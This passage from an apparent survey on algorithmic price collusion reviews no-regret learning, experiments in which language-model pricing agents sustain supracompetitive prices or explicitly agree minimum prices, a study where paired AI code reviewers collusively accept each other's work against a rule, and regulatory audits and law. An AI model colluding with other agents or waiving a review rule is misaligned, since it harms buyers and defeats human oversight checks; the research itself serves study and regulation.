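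Symmetry matters for UCB because the two-price proof relies on both programs processing identical records in the same way. A rival that experiments on its own schedule soon reveals that undercutting is profitable. This is somewhat reassuring for markets where sellers choose their software independently, but less so where competitors buy the same product from one vendor and leave its settings unchanged.

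Results on random exploration differ somewhat between studies. ε-greedy sellers were competitive in both Hansen and colleagues' simulations and these experiments, while Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners explored the same way and cooperated. One possible reason is that the ε-greedy sellers averaged over all past rounds, while the Q-learners gave every new payoff a fixed weight. After a long history, an average changes slowly, so a seller whose rival starts undercutting may take a long time to follow, and their prices diverge. With fixed weights, the seller can follow almost at once. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

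For a seller who wants to avoid accidental coordination, the evidence favours multiplicative weights, or Exp3 if the seller can see only its own profits. However, in Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner's tests, the mean-based version of Exp3 took far longer to reach its final price than multiplicative weights with full feedback, which needed only a few rounds.

### Learning rates

A stronger guarantee does not always produce tougher competition in games of realistic length. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) compared multiplicative weights with a no-swap-regret algorithm built from it by Blum and Mansour's method. Both have guarantees against arbitrary opponents, but the no-swap-regret guarantee is stronger. In one test, two bidders each valued an item at 1 and chose bids in steps of 0.05. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. The table gives average payoffs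 over 1,000 rounds and 100 simulations.

| Bidders | Both learning rates set to 0.5 | Multiplicative weights at 0.1, no-swap-regret at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use multiplicative weights | 0.07 each | 0.12 each |
| One of each | 0.11 each | 0.09 for multiplicative weights, 0.12 for no-swap-regret |
| Both use no-swap-regret | 0.14 each | 0.08 each |

With equal settings, the two bidders with the stronger guarantee, no swap regret, together kept 28% of the item's value, twice as much as two bidders with the weaker one. They kept more because they learned slowly, not because they coordinated. Blum and Mansour's method divides each round's payoffs among as many copies of the algorithm as there are actions, so with about 20 possible bids, each copy at first learns from only about a twentieth of the payoffs. When Xu and colleagues raised the no-swap-regret algorithm's learning rate to compensate,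 its bidders kept less than the others. But the increase was too large, because the no-swap-regret bidders now learned faster than the others.

The faster learner can also gain at the slower one's expense. Xu and colleagues tested the algorithms in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A player gets 1 if both choose its favourite, 0.1 if both choose the other's, and 0 if their choices differ. With equal settings, multiplicative weights averaged 0.70 and the no-swap-regret algorithm averaged 0.36, because multiplicative weights settled on its favourite first and the other algorithm then adapted. After the correction, they averaged 0.53 and 0.55. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both methods quickly learned to defect, every pairing of the two gave the same payoffs.

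These differences arise while the algorithms are still learning, and at such high learning rates their guarantees are loose. In the market with unequal costs, however, Maiti and colleagues found that learning rates still affected prices after ten million rounds. They saw a similar pattern with another standard no-swap-regret method, so the effect isn't limited to Blum and Mansour's. When an equilibrium condition allows a range of prices, as it does in that market, the price buyers pay can depend on a learning rate that neither seller chose with its rival in mind.

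## Do language-model agents coordinate in the same way?

Companies can also use a large language model, a program such as GPT or Claude that replies in text to written instructions, to set prices. In each round, the seller's software sends the model a prompt with its goal, recent prices and profits, and the model's earlier notes. The model replies with a price. These agents have no proven guarantee of low regret against every opponent, so the theorems about no-regret players apply to them only to the extent that their regret happens to be low.

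Early measurements were encouraging. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), commercial and open-source models played repeated games with each other without seeing the payoff table. The games included 100 randomly generated ones with three or four players. In most cases the models' total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. It was often lower than the regret of Follow the Regularised Leader and Follow the Perturbed Leader, and GPT-4 occasionally finished with negative regret. The prompt may also matter, so *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies regret under different descriptions of the game's history, for example with and without the other players' actions.

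Low regret against other language models doesn't imply low regret against everyone. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and Schneider, 2026) considers an agent that predicts its opponent's next action and plays roughly the best reply to that prediction. The paper shows that good predictions on the training data don't guarantee low regret against every opponent. Suppose the model has learned matching pennies from opponents who toss a fair coin. It predicts heads with probability one half, whatever has happened so far. Under that prediction, guessing heads and guessing tails have the same expected payoff, so against an opponent who always shows heads, the agent may guess tails forever and lose every round.

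The repair barely reduces accuracy. A fair coin comes up heads 30 times in a row about once in a billion attempts, so the model could start predicting heads after such a run and hardly ever be wrong about a fair coin. Mohri and colleagues prove that, if the model can use the whole history, every training distribution has a low-regret distribution extremely close to it. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) uses regret as the training objective and proves that a very small model can then settle on a slightly randomised form of fictitious play. Neither result shows that a commercial model has low regret without such a change.

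### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to set prices for both sellers in the standard market for 300 rounds. The prompt included the history of the last 100 rounds and told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was a program. They ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions that differed by only a few lines. The first told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

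Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the second instruction doesn't explain the gap, because agents given the first also said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues found similar results with noisy demand, with sellers using different algorithms, and with the newer GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning.

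A steady monopoly price, unlike the 101-round schedule, leaves each seller with external regret, so no-regret sellers couldn't have kept it up. The GPT-4 sellers resemble Q-learners in this respect.

Language-model firms have also coordinated on quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms that sold several goods divided up the market, each withdrawing from the good its rival could make more cheaply. Some of this would happen under competition too, since a firm with higher costs normally produces less.

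### Avoiding price wars

Q-learners can learn by trial and error that a price cut makes later rounds worse, while a language model may predict this from the start. Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences of the GPT-4 agents' plans and found 239 that mentioned price wars. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from the instruction that led to higher prices.

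To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to rounds 2 to 13 of every run, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. They did this with three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 rounds, for a total of 3,024 restarts. The replacement raised prices substantially. The agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, by less each time, which would make it sensible to avoid price wars.

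Foresight of this kind can support high prices, but it doesn't guarantee them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language-model agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they update their beliefs about the others and learn to respond well. This doesn't determine prices, because a repeated pricing game has some equilibria with competitive prices and others in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. The paper also predicts that agents who consider only the current round will generally fail to sustain the high-price equilibria.

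*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes the same choice as one between preserving a high price and undercutting it for immediate profit. In one run, two sellers alternated between these options and split the profit almost evenly. In another, with four sellers, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from round 74 all four charged the highest price allowed. A similar market with three sellers never settled in this way. These were single runs, so they don't show that adding a fourth seller caused the difference.

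### Four sellers and four models

Most of these experiments used copies of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a larger version of the standard market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Lee tested 11 line-ups, running each 20 times.

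The table covers the last 50 rounds. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds included a price change.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
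| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean competition. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT markets, prices drifted to around 3, so high that many buyers left. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most markets.

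Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee attributes the high prices in Gemini's markets to its opening price, the highest of the four. Most sellers cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then barely changed them, so a market that starts higher tends to stay higher. This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for any single mixture is weak. In the main statistical test, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the average of its component models after correction for the seven comparisons.

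The sellers that kept prices high didn't earn the most from them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, although Lee describes the order as the same.

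Sellers in these markets also have high regret. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round, but one of them could have earned 0.355 by always charging about 1.61. External regret is therefore about 0.15 per round. This doesn't violate a guarantee like Exp3's in a 200-round game, because the bound with 15 prices is about 0.65 per round, more than a seller could ever earn in this market. But regret per round doesn't shrink in a longer game if everyone keeps charging the same price. In a 300-round pilot with copies of a single model, outcomes at the end were essentially the same as 100 rounds earlier.

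Retaliation was also less common than the price-war explanation might suggest. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own price in the next round. After that, they responded to only about a fifth. Lee counted any undercut of at least one cent, so the sellers might still have responded to a deep cut. Either way, they seldom found out whether a deep cut would be profitable.

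Some Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price at which every seller had opened. Lee counts four of these among 20 runs, but also reports that 18 of the 20 earned well above the competitive profit, so there were probably only two. At 3.00, each seller earns about 0.03 per round. One seller could have earned 0.54 by cutting to 1.79. Even if the cut had started a price war that ended at the competitive price, that seller would then have earned 0.08 per round, still more than at 3.00. Yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Careful foresight can't explain this. The agents seem to have treated a stable price as a good one without checking.

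### The same starting point

In the first round, before the agents had seen any prices, Gemini sellers charged 3.00 and Claude sellers 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Neither a schedule nor a shared history explains these opening prices. The models generate text partly at random, so identical answers were not inevitable. The prompt gave a cost of 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5. Perhaps Gemini used the midpoint between the cost and the maximum, and Claude the midpoint of the whole range. Changing the maximum price would test this.

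Copies of a model can coordinate in this way because they share their training and receive nearly the same prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives other examples. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Similar behaviour can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

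Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand market, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they couldn't communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The first case is an ordinary agreement and needs no special theory. In the second, the list gave the agents a shared history to respond to. Matching doesn't show that prices were high, because competing sellers with equal costs also match each other's prices. Anthropic's account doesn't give the price level.

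Agents don't need to share a model to coordinate. In Lee's experiment, the markets that mixed Gemini and Claude had the highest profits. Models from different companies may have learned similar ideas about pricing from similar texts, such as business advice against price wars, but this is only a guess. Fish and colleagues say it is still unknown what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, because researchers can't yet trace behaviour to particular documents.

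The company that made a model is also a poor predictor of how much it coordinates. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both buyers and sellers name prices, sellers run by GPT-4.1 coordinated more than those run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lee found the opposite with smaller models in a different market.

### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

A program built for the 101-round schedule abandons it at the first mismatch. Maiti and colleagues use the same design to reach both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, with a fallback algorithm whose guarantee matches the type of equilibrium. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what language models do after a comparable break, though in a task that didn't involve prices.

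In Cahyono's experiment, two agents checked each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed them to accept the partner's work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so following the rule meant always rejecting. Agents earned 10 points for each correct judgement of the partner's work, so accepting good work earned more points than rejecting it. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After the second such episode, the experiment saved the pair's history and restarted from it under different conditions. It used 15 histories for each of three models.

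| After the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped: episodes in which both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped: episodes in which both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced: how often the remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| The same case: how often the new agent accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

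The remaining agents kept accepting even though the new partner always rejected, so they had no equivalent of the fallback. When the reward continued, the pair often returned to mutual acceptance. With Gemini, pairs reached it within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 runs with two new agents. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar difference. DeepSeek pairs always reached mutual acceptance, even when both agents were new.

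In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, how long agents kept accepting together after the reward ended depended on how much they remembered. Agents that remembered only the last two episodes stopped immediately. Those that remembered five continued for up to three episodes, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Remembering later episodes in which both had accepted without a reward wasn't enough to keep them accepting. Agents with their full history still both accepted in 72% of episodes six to ten.

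This experiment is better evidence about habits than about collusion between sellers. The points for an agent's own judgement depended only on whether the partner's work was correct, so an agent earned points for accepting good work whatever its partner did. By contrast, a seller who keeps its price high loses sales when a rival undercuts it. After the reward stopped, agents lost nothing by accepting. In another version, each improper acceptance lost the agent 10 points, but a correct one also earned 10, so an agent scored the same whether it accepted or rejected good work. Mutual acceptance remained common in that version too, at 66% to 100% of episodes. An explicit warning that named the violation reduced it to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models.

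Cahyono also tried the method on pricing, with GPT-6-Luna in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Three of five markets developed steady high prices. After one seller was replaced, both sellers' prices stayed in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds. This was because the new sellers opened near the maximum price in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price, not because competition returned. In the code-checking task, wiping the agents' memories ended mutual acceptance because new agents followed the rule. Wiping memories in this market would not have lowered prices right away, because new agents started high even with no memory.

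## Can an outsider tell from behaviour that algorithms are coordinating?

A regulator usually sees what pricing programs did but not why. A long enough record can show that a seller kept passing up easy profits, which a competing seller has no reason to do, but it is much harder to show that two sellers coordinated.

### What the record leaves out

An auditor who knows the payoffs and the joint distribution of play can calculate each player's external regret and swap regret, because neither depends on the order of the rounds. The auditor can also see whether prices are high and whether they move together.

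The joint distribution of prices doesn't show what led to what. Suppose that in 100 rounds, two sellers both charge 10 in 94 rounds, one undercuts the other in one round, and both charge 2 in the remaining five. The joint distribution is the same whether those five rounds came straight after the undercut, which would look like retaliation, or were scattered through the record, in which case they could have been ordinary sales.

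Even a full record in the right order doesn't show which program produced it. If a threat works, the seller never has to carry it out, so a program that would punish a price cut can leave the same record as one that would ignore it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives a more extreme case, in which a seller secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a colluding program and a competitive one. The record comes from only one of the two programs, so no test can use it to estimate the regret averaged over the coin toss. The paper concludes that an audit has to judge what happened rather than the algorithm behind it.

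Correlated prices aren't proof of coordination either. Hartline and colleagues (2024) point out that hotels in a business district face higher demand during the week. Every hotel knows what day it is, so their prices can rise and fall together without collusion.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington discussed having regulators read the source code of a firm's program or run the program on simulated markets. Hartline and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Reading code is expensive, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a program built on a neural network. Simulations can cover only a small share of the situations the program will meet, and a firm could design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

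### A test for missed profits

The 2024 paper proposes auditing the data each program logs while in use. A seller passes if its calibrated regret, or swap regret, is low for at least one plausible production cost. The paper calls this plausible non-collusion. Each seller is tested separately, so it can pass whatever its rivals do. Sellers can also respond to shared information, such as the day of the week, and still pass.

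For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities from which the program drew the price, but not the rivals' prices or the demand formula. The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate how much would have sold at other prices, as Exp3 does.

This works only for prices that the seller might have charged. The original test therefore required every price to have some chance of being drawn in every round, which excluded a seller who always avoids 3.00 because 2.99 looks cheaper. The 2025 refinement drops this requirement and makes the worst assumption that fits the data about any price the seller could not have charged. Demand never rises with price, so sales at such a price would have been at most those at the next lower price the seller could have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Regret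 calculated this way is called pessimistic.

For example, suppose a seller with a cost of 0.10 always charges 0.60 and sells to 40% of buyers, which earns it 0.20 per buyer. If prices move in steps of 0.05, the auditor has to assume that 0.55 would have sold to everyone and earned 0.45. The seller's pessimistic regret is therefore 0.25, even if 0.60 was the best price. To pass, the seller would have to occasionally try lower prices and show that they earn less. The test puts this burden on sellers by design, and the paper proves that a more lenient test would sometimes pass sellers whose regret is high.

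The audit has four steps:

1. For each pair of prices, estimate what the seller would have gained by replacing the first with the second, using the pessimistic sales figures.
2. For each price, take the best replacement, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every cost in the plausible range, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the result is at most 2r, where r is a level of regret that the regulator chooses.

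Suppose there are k prices, the highest is p̄, and every price that the seller might charge in a round has a probability of at least π. The paper states that the audit is reliable once the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

A seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α. Between these levels, a seller may pass or fail.

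With 15 prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 1%, r = 0.01 and α = 5%, the formula requires about 420 billion rounds of data, or 13,000 years at one round per second. The true requirement seems to be four times as large, because the proof needs an error margin of at most r/2 and this many rounds only reduces it to r. These are worst-case figures. The paper says that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales, and leaves reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

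The auditor can sometimes do without the logged probabilities. If a program changes them slowly, as multiplicative weights does at a low learning rate, the frequency of each price over a short period is a good estimate of its probability. But nobody has yet designed a test that shows from the data whether a program changes its probabilities slowly enough.

### When the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs

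A high price can look just like a competitive price charged by a seller with high costs. The 2025 paper shows this with two Q-learners that had no memory of past prices. Their costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. In most of 100 runs, each lasting a million rounds, the learners settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65.

The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, this seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because even the exact regret, calculated from the rival's actual prices, was low at an assumed cost of 0.25.

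The regulator would therefore have to find out what costs are reasonable in each market. The paper suggests that software vendors could be required to log the costs sellers enter. Those logs would help with the Q-learners, which had the correct costs and still arrived at high prices, but not with a seller who enters a false cost.

The comparison with 0.006 also leaves out the error margin. The Q-learners experimented in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices. By the paper's formula, this makes the margin at 95% confidence about 150 per round, in a market where no seller can earn as much as 1 per round. A seller who experimented this rarely could not pass the formal audit after a million rounds, however competitive its prices were.

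### Low prices first, high prices later

The refined audit keeps calibrated regret as its standard because external regret can miss high prices even when neither seller has private information. The 2025 paper proves this with two sellers who have no costs and can charge 1, 2 or 3 (or 0, which is never worth charging). The table gives the first seller's profit first and leaves out some very small adjustments.

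| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

The best correlated equilibrium for both sellers is to charge 2 in every round. Suppose instead that both charge 1 for T rounds and then 3 for another 1.1T rounds. Averaged over all 2.1T rounds, their profits compare as follows:

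| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual profit | 1.259 | 0.788 |
| Always charging 1 | 0.749 | 0.600 |
| Always charging 2 | 1.257 | 0.787 |
| Always charging 3 | 1.259 | 0.788 |
| Best replacement for each price | 1.333 | 0.828 |
| Both always charging 2 | 1.230 | 0.770 |

No fixed price would have earned either seller more, so both pass a test of external regret. They fail a test of calibrated regret because each could have earned more by changing one of its prices. Averaged over all rounds, seller 1 would have earned 0.074 more per round by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 would have earned 0.039 more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3.

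Only seller 1 has to plan this. Seller 2 can be any mean-based learner, such as multiplicative weights. While seller 1 charges 1, seller 2 earns 0.385 at a price of 1 and almost the same at 3, but only 0.300 at 2. The small adjustments put 1 slightly ahead, so seller 2 charges 1. After seller 1 moves up to 3, a price of 3 soon has the best total for seller 2. Seller 2 would now earn 0.075 more per round at 2 than at 3, but the total for 2 starts 0.085T behind and would need about 1.13T rounds to catch up, and the game ends just before then.

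Buyers lose little in this example, paying 2.05 on average compared with 2 in the equilibrium. The example proves that sellers can charge supracompetitive prices and still pass a test of external regret, but it doesn't prove that the harm has to be large.

An auditor who knew the order of the rounds could also catch both sellers by using a dynamic benchmark that changes price once. This would not work if the sellers had mixed the low and high rounds in short cycles.

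### Could an audit also forbid useful correlation?

Sellers can pass a test of calibrated regret even if their prices are correlated. A stricter auditor might also fail any seller that earned more than it could have earned by keeping to any one fixed price, reasoning that the seller's prices must have contained useful information about what its rivals were doing.

The outcomes that would satisfy both tests are the correlated equilibria in which each player would have done just as well by playing some fixed action. Hartline and colleagues call these equilibria information-value-free in their July 2026 paper.

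Someone who knows the whole game can find such an equilibrium quickly. For each possible pair of best fixed actions, one per player, the conditions form a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With 15 prices per seller there are 225 of these programs, and at least one has a solution.

Learners can't rely on reaching one, and the paper's proof sketch explains why. A player chooses among three actions, and its payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in:

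| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the game | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the player has no swap regret, however long the first state lasts.

1. In the first half the player has to choose action 1, or it would have regret if the state never changed. It earns 250.
2. In the second half it can stay with action 1 for at most 250 rounds. Beyond that, it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout.
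3. It can't choose action 3 in the second half, because action 2 would have earned more in those rounds. It therefore chooses action 2 for at least 250 rounds.

The player earns at least 250 − 250 + 250 = 250 in total, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0. Yet the player fails the stricter test by at least 0.25 per round. A player who switched to action 2 immediately would earn 750 and fail by 0.75 per round, so the stricter test would penalise the player who adapts best.

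In the full theorem, a learner that adjusts gradually replaces the changing state, so its opponent faces different conditions early and late in the game. Multiplicative weights, Follow the Perturbed Leader and projected gradient ascent all adjust gradually, as do the versions of them built with Blum and Mansour's method. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that guess an equilibrium, check it and jump to another guess.

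A regulator that imposed the stricter test on every market would therefore fail some sellers for learning well. The paper instead recommends testing algorithms on data from real use, giving legal protection to those that pass, and looking more closely at shared vendors and at data that competitors pool.

### Sellers that the audit might misjudge

An honest seller can pass the audit while an optimiser raises prices in the same market, as in the Bertrand example discussed earlier. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* replies that the optimiser would fail, which is a good answer if every seller must be audited. If the audit is voluntary, or if the regulator audits only the seller that someone complained about, a pass is no evidence that the market's prices are competitive.

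Honest learners may also fail the test at first. With 15 prices, a petrol station that changed its price every hour would need more than 180 years to reach the 1.6 million rounds that the earlier bound requires for a swap regret of 0.01. The paper addresses a related objection, that a seller might fail simply because its algorithm prices badly. It argues that banning bad algorithms would be a small burden, because sellers use algorithms to make money and good ones are easy to find. This argument doesn't cover a seller whose good algorithm hasn't had time to learn. A regulator could start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as more data comes in, but colluding sellers would benefit from the same leniency.

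The rule may also push firms towards particular algorithms. Hartline and colleagues argued in 2024 that firms could adapt any good algorithm to collect the necessary data with little loss of performance. The 2025 version is even more flexible, but it favours programs that experiment regularly and record the probability of choosing each price. Even multiplicative weights would need changes. It never rules out a price, but it soon makes bad prices extremely unlikely, and dividing by such tiny probabilities makes the error margin huge. A firm using it would have to set a minimum probability for each price or drop some prices. The extra experiments cost money and count towards the seller's regret.

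### What competition law looks for

Courts in the United States look for an agreement rather than measuring regret. According to the 2024 paper, recent decisions require evidence of an express agreement, so firms don't break the law merely by keeping prices high in anticipation of each other's reactions. This is partly because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will respond. Courts can infer a conspiracy from parallel prices only if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

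Lawyers have something more concrete to point to when competitors share a pricing tool. In June 2026, three California drivers filed a proposed class action in federal court against the fuel-pricing software company Kalibrate and several fuel retailers, including Marathon, BP and Circle K (*Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, 2026). According to MLex, a legal news service, the complaint's central claim is that the stations made agreements to outsource their pricing decisions to Kalibrate's software.

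The Associated Press report *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that stations gave Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales volumes, and that the software discouraged stations from undercutting competitors. The plaintiffs also allege that a "restoration" tool helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at about the same time. The defendants run more than 1,700 stations in California. None of the companies immediately responded to the Associated Press.

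Hartline and colleagues cite a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched to algorithmic pricing. This supports the idea that pricing software can reduce competition, but it doesn't show what Kalibrate's software did.

Insurance Journal (2026) describes the suit as among the first under Assembly Bill 325, a California law on shared pricing algorithms that took effect in January 2026. The law's definition covers any method "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to influence a price, as quoted in *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a notice to fuel companies from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight. Hartline and colleagues (2026) cite the law as an example of a complete ban on algorithms, but that description seems too broad. The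 definition could cover two sellers who bought the same program from one vendor, if the program used competitor data, but it probably would not cover two who each developed their own Q-learner, even if their prices ended up just as high.

European law can reach further, because Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and several companies can hold such a position together. On 3 September 2026, the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* page. The *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) state that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination, without any agreement. The Commission looks at whether the companies can reach a common understanding, monitor each other and deter departures from that understanding, and whether competitors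 or customers could disrupt the arrangement.

According to the guidelines, algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties may help dissimilar companies coordinate, and AI may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. A footnote adds that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone made a threat or retaliated, because the prospect of a return to normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent. The fallback in the 101-round schedule could be such a deterrent. This description fits two UCB sellers less well, which keep prices high only because neither learns that undercutting is profitable.

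A dominant position isn't illegal in itself, however, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse. The new guidelines deal only with conduct that excludes competitors. Their account of dominance also applies to excessive-pricing cases, but they don't explain when a price that several algorithms keep high would count as excessive. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement against collective dominance based on tacit coordination has been rare.

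## When does coordination help the group, and how can designers obtain it?

When sellers coordinate on high prices, they harm buyers. But on a road network or shared servers, the players suffer from the congestion they cause, so coordination can benefit all of them. A designer of software for such a group needs to know how badly independent learners can do as a group and what would improve their results.

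### What a group can lose when everyone chooses separately

Suppose three delivery firms each choose between a short and a long route. The delay on a road, in minutes, equals the number of firms using it.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | Roads A, D | Roads B, C, E |
| Firm 2 | Roads B, E | Roads A, C, F |
| Firm 3 | Roads C, F | Roads A, B, D |

If all three firms take their short routes, no two share a road, and each trip takes 2 minutes. If all three take their long routes, roads A, B and C each carry two firms, and each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. Yet no firm would gain by switching alone. If firm 1 switched, it would share road A with both other firms and road D with firm 3, so its trip would still take 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although they take 2.5 times as long as the short ones.

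The price of anarchy is this kind of ratio: the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A low price of anarchy for Nash equilibria is reassuring only if the players reach one, and learners may not. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, shows that many such bounds apply to all no-regret play as well, because their proofs rely on a property called smoothness. Write W(a) for the total payoff from a combination of actions a. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two combinations a and a*,

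Σᵢ uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a).

The left side adds up what each player would earn by switching alone from its part of a to its part of a* while the others stay at a. If a* is much better than a, the condition means that some players would do well by switching even if the others didn't.

The bound on no-regret play takes four steps:

1. Let a* be the combination with the highest total payoff. Player i's part of it is a single fixed action, so a player with no external regret earns on average at least as much as a*ᵢ would have earned.
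2. Adding this up over all players, the average total payoff is at least the average of the left side of the smoothness condition.
3. By smoothness, that is at least λW(a*) − μ × (average total payoff).
4. Moving the last term to the other side gives average total payoff ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × W(a*).

If each of n players still has regret of r per round, the bound is lower by nr/(1 + μ). The argument does not require play to settle down or the players' actions to be independent, so it applies to every coarse correlated equilibrium.

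For costs, the condition becomes Σᵢ Cᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(a*) + μC(a), with μ below 1, and the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum. Roughgarden shows that every routing game in which delays rise linearly with the number of users is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of 2.5. The delivery example reaches this bound. Each firm's trip would take 5 minutes if it switched alone, so the left side of the condition is 15, and the right side is 5/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 15 = 15.

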